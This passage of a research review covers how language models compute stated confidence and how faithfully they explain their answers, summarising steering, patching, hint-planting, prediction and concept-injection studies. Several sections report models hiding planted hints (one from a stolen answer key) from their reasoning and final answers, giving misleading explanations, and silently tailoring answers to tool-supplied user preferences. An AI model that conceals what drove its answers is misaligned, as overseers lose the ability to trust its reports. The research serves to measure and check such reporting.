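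6. If logprobs are available, read them in the prompt that produced the answer, and see whether they predict errors that the stated score misses. If not, sample several answers on a subset of questions and use their agreement.
7. Try to move the score without changing the question. Add praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark, and move the answer into a user message. Large shifts mean that ordinary users will move the score by accident.
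8. Fit any correction on half of the questions, and test it and the threshold on the other half. Repeat this whenever the prompt or the model changes, since Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token scores in one context did not carry over to another.

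## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

Experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) favour what the paper calls cached retrieval, in which a model evaluates its answer as it finishes writing it, keeps the result in its activations, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. The alternative, which the paper calls just-in-time computation, is that the model works out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and the answer.

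### Where the model holds its confidence

The main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The model reads a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with a colon, where the model produces its rating. The model can attend only to earlier text, so its activations at the line break can't contain anything about the request for a rating, which comes later. If those activations control the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before it read the request.

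The researchers first tried steering, or adding a chosen pattern to the activations. They averaged the activations for 25 answers the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence, not correctness. Adding this pattern at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the information sits at the line break first and moves to the colon later. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break, at an earlier colon in the instructions, or at the colon before the answer, which shows that disturbing just any nearby token doesn't change the rating.

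Patching tests whether the line break holds enough information to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so the model could no longer evaluate the answer, and its high ratings fell to the lowest step. They then put back the original activations at one position and one layer. Doing this at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, but doing it at the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the rating comes directly from those activations.

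In the reverse test, called noising, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at one position with an average over high- and low-confidence questions. This partly disrupted the ratings at the line break or the final colon, but had no effect at the token after the line break.

Despite these results, the activations at the line break may hold a summary of the answer's content rather than an evaluation of it. The researchers tested this by copying those activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a confident answer, and activations from a high-confidence question raised the rating of an unconfident one. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The question and answer in the model's input stayed the same, so the copied activations must have carried something specific to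 confidence.

Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, peaking at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, peaking at layers 22 to 28.

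### How much of the rating takes this route

The experiments give clearer evidence that this route exists than of how much the rating depends on it. Patching the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, partly because the damaged answer still affected every other position. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the final colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the hundred or so tokens in between could relay the information. In that prompt, stopping all later tokens from attending to the last token of the answer changed 50% of ratings. When only the path through the line break was left open, 20% of ratings still changed, so other paths must also carry some of the information.

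The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, except that noising the line break had no effect in Magistral. Probes could also predict Magistral's rating from its reasoning trace, especially near the end, so the model probably had a second source for the rating. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway but not the only one.

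These ratings are grounded in the sense defined earlier, because changing an internal variable changes the report. The experiments don't test for privileged access, so another model that read the same question and answer might well reach the same evaluation.

### More than token probability

The stored signal appears to be more than a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the highest, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

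Interventions at the colon before the answer give a second reason to doubt the simple account. The activations there produce the probabilities for the answer's first token, so changing them should change a rating based on token probability. But steering, patching and noising them all left the rating unchanged. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found a weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability.

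The extra information doesn't make the rating more accurate. In Gemma, average token probability was slightly better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The 38% measures what a probe can find in the activations, and the model may not use all of it. The figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best, and probes could read confidence at positions where steering had no effect.

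### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined how the confidence models state relates to the accuracy that can be predicted from their activations. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three open families. For each question, they measured how often a model was right across 50 attempts, then trained a probe to predict that rate from activations recorded before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

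Each probe defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 if they are the same, through 0 if they are at right angles, to −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Because comparing a single pair of directions can miss a more complicated relationship, Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe for stated confidence still explained 96–99% as much variance as before. They conclude that the models have usable information about their own accuracy but don't use it when they state a confidence.

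They also found that the relationship depends on the prompt. For this comparison, they replaced the probe directions with differences between group averages, such as the average for high-confidence questions minus the average for low-confidence ones. With prompts for a confidence rating alone, the confidence and accuracy directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. With prompts for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model wrongly treats signs of effort as signs of competence.

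The name is misleading, however, because the effect can't come from the reasoning itself. The combined prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect might come from how a model prepares for a prompt that sets two tasks. The result is a reason not to ask for a rating and then a solution in one prompt, but it isn't evidence against asking for confidence once the answer is finished.

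### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings of existing answers, while Miao and Ungar studied forecasts made before there was any answer. Miao and Ungar's prompts therefore had no line break after an answer where the model could store an evaluation. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering, and found that confidence stated afterward was better calibrated and more predictive of correctness in nearly every setting. The gains were usually modest, and were largest in mathematics.

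The findings also concern different questions. A model can evaluate its answer automatically, store the result and report it faithfully even when the evaluation is poor. The disagreement is over how to interpret the stored signal. Kumaran and colleagues call it a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar's results suggest that other parts of the activations contain better information about accuracy.

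Some of the distortion seems to enter at the last step, when the model turns its activations into a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had rated highly. They kept the cases in which replacing the wrong answer with the correct one made the model less confident, then traced which components produced the wrong answer's high rating. In both models, these were mostly in the middle and late layers and acted at the final position, where the model produces the number. Cutting less than 0.6% of the connections between components removed 74–79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. The researchers chose these cases for their overconfidence, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary answers. Still, the result shows how a model could store a reasonable evaluation of its answer and then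 report an inflated figure.

### What the number predicts

If a model's stated confidence contains information beyond token probability but predicts correctness no better, the extra information must be about something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that it reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

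In this study, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing that another task would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain and say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The gap was about the same in reasoning models as in the others. Token probability showed no such gap.

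If stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness, and a model abstained whenever that estimate was low, stated confidence would still predict abstention better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation for the gap by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four non-reasoning models, what remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

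This test cannot distinguish between two explanations of what Kumaran found. The remainder might be a separate readiness to commit, or it might only be the errors in an estimate of correctness that the model also uses to decide whether to commit. If a model misjudges an answer and relies on the same misjudgement when it decides, the error will predict the decision but not whether the answer is right. Either way, high stated confidence is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

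The activations show a similar split. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained probes on the position just after the answer, before the model had seen the choice between committing and abstaining. One probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the choice depends entirely on the model, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. But the two probe directions were also nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.01). This extends a result similar to Miao and Ungar's to a larger model and to the moment after answering.

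### Whether confidence changes what the model does

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence causes a model to abstain or only predicts that it will. They steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence on four-option questions with a fifth option to abstain. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. According to their analysis, 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstain option and the four answers, and 26% from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

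The evidence for a causal effect of confidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers built the steering pattern by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where it was only slightly more probable. The pattern may therefore contain a tendency to abstain as well as confidence. The model also picks the most probable option, so finding that probability moved away from the abstain option is nearly the same as finding that the model abstained less.

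Kumaran's commitment study avoids the first problem. It derived the steering pattern for stated confidence from the first stage, when the model could not abstain, and removed the part of the pattern shared with token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with this pattern still made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with.

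In the abstention study, Gemma's activations just before it answered a multiple-choice question already explained 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated later. On the trivia questions, where the model had to produce its own answer, the signal at that point was weaker and interventions there had no effect. A likely reason is that a list of options gives the model something to evaluate before it answers.

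A statement of confidence in a model's reasoning trace also affects what the model does next. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted one sentence at the end of reasoning models' traces, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool for help. Across nine open models and two question-answering tasks, the doubtful sentence led to more tool calls than the confident one in every case, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference ranged from 1.3 points for one model on one task to 66.5 for another. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, two larger models accessed through providers, it was between 53 and 70 points.

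The changes had little to do with whether the model needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it had failed alone, or switched to answering alone on one it had solved. A median of 42% of changes met this standard, only 2 points more than random selection would give. The design partly explains this result, because the inserted sentences carried no information about the problem and a model that always followed them would do no better than random. To target its changes well, a model had to follow the sentence when it was right and override it when it was wrong. The models overrode it on many problems, but their selection of these problems was seldom much better than random. Without any inserted sentence, they had called the tool slightly more often on problems they couldn't solve than on those they could, by a median of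 5.6 points.

The experimenters wrote these sentences, so the study doesn't show how a model responds to its own confidence reports. But it suggests that if an agent states its confidence before deciding whether to seek help, an inflated number could make it less likely to ask. A builder can avoid this by recording the decision first, then asking for the number in a separate run. If the number is supposed to guide the decision, the builder should check that the agent uses the tool on the right problems, which the overall rate of tool calls doesn't show.

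## Checking what a model says its answer depended on

Researchers can score a model's stated confidence against an answer key, but they have no list of the true causes of an answer to compare with the model's explanation. If a model rejects a loan application and says the applicant's debts were too high, researchers have to test that explanation with experiments. They can change the debts and see whether the answer changes. They can add an influence of their own and see whether the explanation mentions it. Or they can show the explanation to an observer and see whether it helps the observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

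### One diagnosis, three tests

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models patient records like the one below, but the results in this example are invented. A man in his forties has chest pain that isn't typical of angina, a flat ST segment (an abnormality on his heart trace), and normal cholesterol. The model answers that he does not have heart disease, and explains that he is fairly young and his cholesterol is normal.

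To check the claim about age, a researcher changes the man's age to 65, leaves the rest of the record alone and asks again. Answers vary from run to run, so the researcher runs each version 30 times. Suppose the model diagnoses heart disease in 2 of 30 runs on the original record, in 25 of 30 when the man is 65, and in 3 of 30 when he is still in his forties but has high cholesterol. These results support the claim about age but not the claim about cholesterol.

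For the planting test, the researcher restores the original record and adds a sentence stating that a senior cardiologist believes the man has heart disease. If the model now diagnoses heart disease, the added sentence very probably caused the change, and an explanation that cites only the flat ST segment leaves it out. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the rule that an explanation should mention the added factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. There are four cases to check, because the factor may or may not change the decision and the explanation may or may not mention it.

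| | Explanation mentions the cardiologist | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis changed | Faithful | Leaves out a cause |
| Diagnosis did not change | Names a false cause | Faithful |

Many planting studies score only the top row, so a model that mentioned every planted sentence would get full marks, whether or not the sentence affected its answer.

For the prediction test, an observer (usually another model) sees the original record, the diagnosis and the record of a second, similar patient. The observer predicts what the first model will answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If accuracy over many patients rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the observer's errors. Mayne and colleagues call this fraction the normalized simulatability gain:

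NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it misled the observer.

### Changing the named factor

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the edit test and ran it on ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator, a second model working as an agent, renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier"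 and "offset" did not. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. Such an investigation takes 5 to 15 edits and costs one or two dollars, so a builder can afford to run it on any puzzling answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because models react to trivial changes in wording. For example, adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower performance. If an answer flips after an edit, the change in wording may be responsible rather than the factor being tested. The test is still worth using with controls. Repeated runs of the same prompt show how much the answer varies without an edit, and a similar-sized edit to an irrelevant part of the prompt shows how much it varies after any edit. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out cases where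 the output shifted for no apparent reason, as when a story's heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording.

In a variant of the test, the model itself has to find an edit that changes its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text, judging either whether a film review was positive or how two sentences were logically related. It then tried to change its own label by rewriting the text as little as possible. The researchers gave the rewritten text back to the same model to check whether the label changed.

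Larger models' edits flipped the label much more often. The correlation between model size and the share of labels flipped was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in that share. Larger models also made more of their edits to words that human annotators had marked as evidence (a correlation of 0.78). Prompting the model to identify its reasons first made the explanations look better, with smaller edits that were closer to the human evidence, but these edits flipped the label less often and so described the model's behaviour less well.

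The 0.87 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. An edit that flips the label shows what would have changed the answer, which may not be what produced it. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" in a film review would also flip the label for almost any competent reader, so the larger models may just be better at reading and rewriting. A test that distinguishes self-knowledge from this general skill would compare how reliably a model flips its own labels with how reliably an equally capable model flips them.

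### Asking a model for its weights

Many decisions depend on several factors to different degrees, and a yes or no for each factor loses most of the information. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could report how much each factor mattered. The model learns random preferences from example choices and then has to report them. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same design to look inside a model.

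Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 example choices, 50 for each of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option o with the higher total

Σᵢ ωᵢ oᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight on attribute i and oᵢ is the option's normalized value on it.

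The researchers used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In ten further conversations per character, the researchers asked the model to consider a choice but state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense as the explanation. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. They are accurate enough to identify an attribute that matters a great deal, but not to rank two that matter about equally.

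Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to describe themselves. They showed each model correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For comparison, the highest correlation researchers have found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

To check whether the gain extended beyond preferences instilled by fine-tuning, the researchers tested the models on 100 new characters facing new kinds of choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models had not been fine-tuned on these characters, so they had to rely on what they already assumed about them. The improvement carried over in full, with training in self-description raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

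It is less clear what carried over. Common sense can't help a model guess random weights, but it probably guides both the choice and the report when a model picks a cereal for Jean Valjean. The untrained models can't serve as a control here, and the study did not test whether an outsider could have guessed the weights equally well. Some of the gain may come from learning how to use the scale. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all, since the fine-tuning that instilled the weights may also have instilled a tendency to report them. They tested only choices between options with several attributes, so the result doesn't show that a model can explain a diagnosis or a line of code.

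### Planting a hint

Most of what researchers know about the causes models leave out of their explanations comes from planting hints in prompts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these features changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

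Young repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One cited a Stanford professor, one told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and one claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. This happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

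On average, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and the supposed earlier answer 35.5%. Model size explained almost none of the variation. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, similarly found that disclosure during reinforcement learning depended on the training data, and that better task performance did not reliably bring more disclosure.

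These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are scored. Young also used a more lenient method, which accepted any trace containing keywords such as "professor" and sent the rest to three judge models.

| Model | Keywords, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
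| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the lenient method and seventh under the strict one. For the professor hint, the overall rate was 97.3% under the lenient method and 53.9% under the strict one. The two methods differ on traces that mention the professor but then present the conclusion as independent reasoning. The choice of judge probably also explains part of the gap between Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and the 39% from 2025, along with more explicit hints and possible updates to the model, so the gap should not be read as progress.

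The study's largest gap is between the trace and the final answer. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. Another possible explanation is that the answers were brief because the prompt asked models to choose an option, not to give sources. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

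Outsiders can't run the same test on the newest commercial models because the providers release only a summary of the reasoning. The LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* covers Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and recent GPT and Gemini models, but notes that their results, which were judged on summaries, are not directly comparable with those of older models. It also finds that models disclose incorrect hints more reliably than correct ones. Young cites an earlier, more extreme case in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

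### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues argue that planted hints will become less informative as models improve, because better models follow them less often. Their prediction test doesn't require the model to make a mistake. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, both questions in a pair came from real records that differed in at most two features, so neither described an implausible case. Five models served as observers.

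Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models answer inconsistently. With Qwen3-32B's explanations, observers reached an NSG of 35.6%, but even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

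Explanations also misled observers. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The rate was highest for the smallest models and mostly between 6% and 9% for the large commercial ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its stated principle implied that it would continue straight again, but it chose to swerve.

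To test whether the models were drawing on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families, raising NSG by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. The advantage is statistically clear but small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so about nine-tenths of the benefit came from information another model could supply.

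Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged access in a different way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers, and also trained each model on the other's data. Neither model predicted its own changes better than the other model did. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, because that study compared written explanations, while this one compared yes-or-no predictions after training and used only two small models. But any advantage from self-knowledge seems too slight to show up in every test.

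Prediction tests can also be misleading, because the observer may not use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers. They balanced the test so that the classifier was right on exactly half the items, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 50%. Observers who saw only the task description and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores little. On one set of biographies, an explanation that linked "dentist" to dentistry and teeth produced the same score as one that linked it to professors and scholarship.

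When the category names were replaced with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring "explanation" told the observer which real category each label stood for, but nothing about how the classifier worked. Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting how well the observer predicts without the explanation. The resulting gain can still be low because the observer ignored a good explanation, or high because of information that isn't about causes.

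### Why the tests can disagree

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two automated faithfulness measures to the same explanations and got conflicting results for about half of them. Some of the conflict arises because one measure gives a continuous score, from which the researchers labelled the top quarter of each dataset "faithful", while the other measure has no quota. Other causes of disagreement would remain wherever the thresholds were set.

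A hypothetical model diagnoses heart disease whenever a patient has at least two of three risk factors: age over 60, high cholesterol and a flat ST segment. One patient is 65 and has high cholesterol but a normal ST segment. The model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. The edit test confirms that the diagnosis depended on age, because lowering the age to 60 or below would change it. But the explanation leaves out cholesterol, which mattered just as much.

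The prediction test may not detect the omission. Suppose the model classifies ten similar patients as healthy, of whom eight are younger and two have normal cholesterol. An observer who assumes that similar patients get the same diagnosis will be wrong about all ten. An observer who has read the explanation will be right about the eight younger ones, for an NSG of 0.8. The explanation scores well because most of the patients in the set happened to be younger.

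Suppose a patient has all three risk factors and the model cites high cholesterol. When the researcher lowers the cholesterol, two factors remain and the diagnosis stays the same, so the claim fails the edit test. Claims citing age or the ST segment would fail too, leaving the diagnosis with no cause. The researcher has to change two factors at a time to see what each contributes, which is one reason Mayne and colleagues allow their records to differ in two features. Correct hints raise the same difficulty. If a model would have found the right answer anyway, removing the hint changes nothing, and it is hard to tell whether an explanation that omits the hint is incomplete.

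An explanation can also pass the planting test but be of little use for prediction, or the reverse. If an explanation omits the cardiologist's opinion, it fails the planting test, but an observer may still be able to use it to predict the model's answers for other patients perfectly, because their records contain no such opinion. An explanation that lists every item in the record will mention anything a researcher plants there, but it gives an observer almost no help in predicting the model's answers.

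Which test a builder needs depends on what the explanations are for. If a rejected applicant will use the explanation to decide what to change, the builder needs the edit test, applied to combinations of factors as well as single ones. An auditor worried about improper influence needs a test with planted hints like those that might occur in practice. A good result on one of these tests does not replace the other test, and a model with a high average on the prediction test can still give a seriously misleading explanation in one case out of fifteen.

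### Retrieved documents and citations

A citation is also a claim about what an answer depended on. A document can support an answer without having influenced it, because the model may have learned the fact in training or taken it from another document. A researcher can apply the edit test by removing the cited document and running the question again, then doing the same with a document that the model retrieved but didn't cite. If two documents contain the same fact, the researcher has to remove both.

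The evidence on whether models disclose their use of retrieved material is indirect and not encouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied how 15 open models handled information about a user's preferences. In one scenario, the question concerns a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the material reveals the user's politics. The researchers put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up. They also compared a plain summary of the preference with raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

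Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers measured the share whose traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. In all 15 models, the share was lower when the information came through a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). The share was also lower in every model when the information was raw material.

Some of the silent matches may be coincidences. Each scenario appeared with both opposing preferences, so a model that took a side for unrelated reasons could match the stated preference up to half the time. The overall rate of matching was only 43% to 58%. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by keeping only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the preference. If information from a tool had less effect on the answers, coincidences would make up more of the matches there and explain part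 of the gap.

Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how it had shaped the answer. The share of all answers that followed the preference without recording the decision differed depending on whether the preference came from the tool or the user's message. The instruction narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded use of the user's message increased. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models narrowed it by disclosing more about what the tool had returned. An instruction to cite sources is therefore not enough to establish which documents an answer used. A builder who needs to know should remove documents and run the question again.

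## Checking reports of internal states

To test a report about an internal state, a researcher has to change the state without changing the text, because the model could base its report on a change in the text instead. The usual method is concept injection, which was used in Lindsey's experiments. The researcher adds the activation pattern for a known concept, such as bread, to the model's internal activations and asks whether the model notices anything. The researcher chose the concept, so they can check the report against it.

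### How concept injection works

To find a model's pattern for a word, Lindsey gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it began to answer, and subtracted the average for other words. The remainder, v, is specific to bread. The injection then changes the activations h at one layer to

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" on some trials, and asked the model whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" can simply read the word back.

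Lindsey tested 50 words on nine Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, each succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Among the other models, the more capable ones were not clearly better. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Base models and some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave so many false alarms that their reports were useless. All nine models came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for current models.

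Most trials failed. The model usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones garbled its text or took over the response. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To check whether injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Opus 4.1 also still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it did not have to claim a detection to mention the injected concept. But the result depends on telling the model what to look for. When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised yes answers from 20% to 42%, and only 2 of 50 responses hinted at the injected concept.

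In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that word, the model said it was intentional. The text was identical in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the earlier activations.

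Models can also distinguish an injected concept from the text they are reading. Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, and all the models did well above chance at naming the concept and copying the sentence correctly. Models do this less reliably with images. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that models shown a real image often reported the injected concept as visible in it. Replacing the image's activations with those of a plain grey image by layer 15 restored correct reports, but replacing them later did not.

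### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of responses at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

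About three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things too. If the models had partly recognised the concept, their wrong guesses should instead have been close to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald then showed that detection and naming respond to different changes. The model normally replies "Ok" to the instructions. When they replaced "Ok" with the injected word, Qwen's naming rate rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began to write, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The timing of the guesses also supported this. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's response, while right ones took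 up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The models name the concept correctly only later, because the injection keeps pushing them to write about it. If so, correct naming adds little to the evidence for introspection and resembles the earlier example of the model stimulated to write "love".

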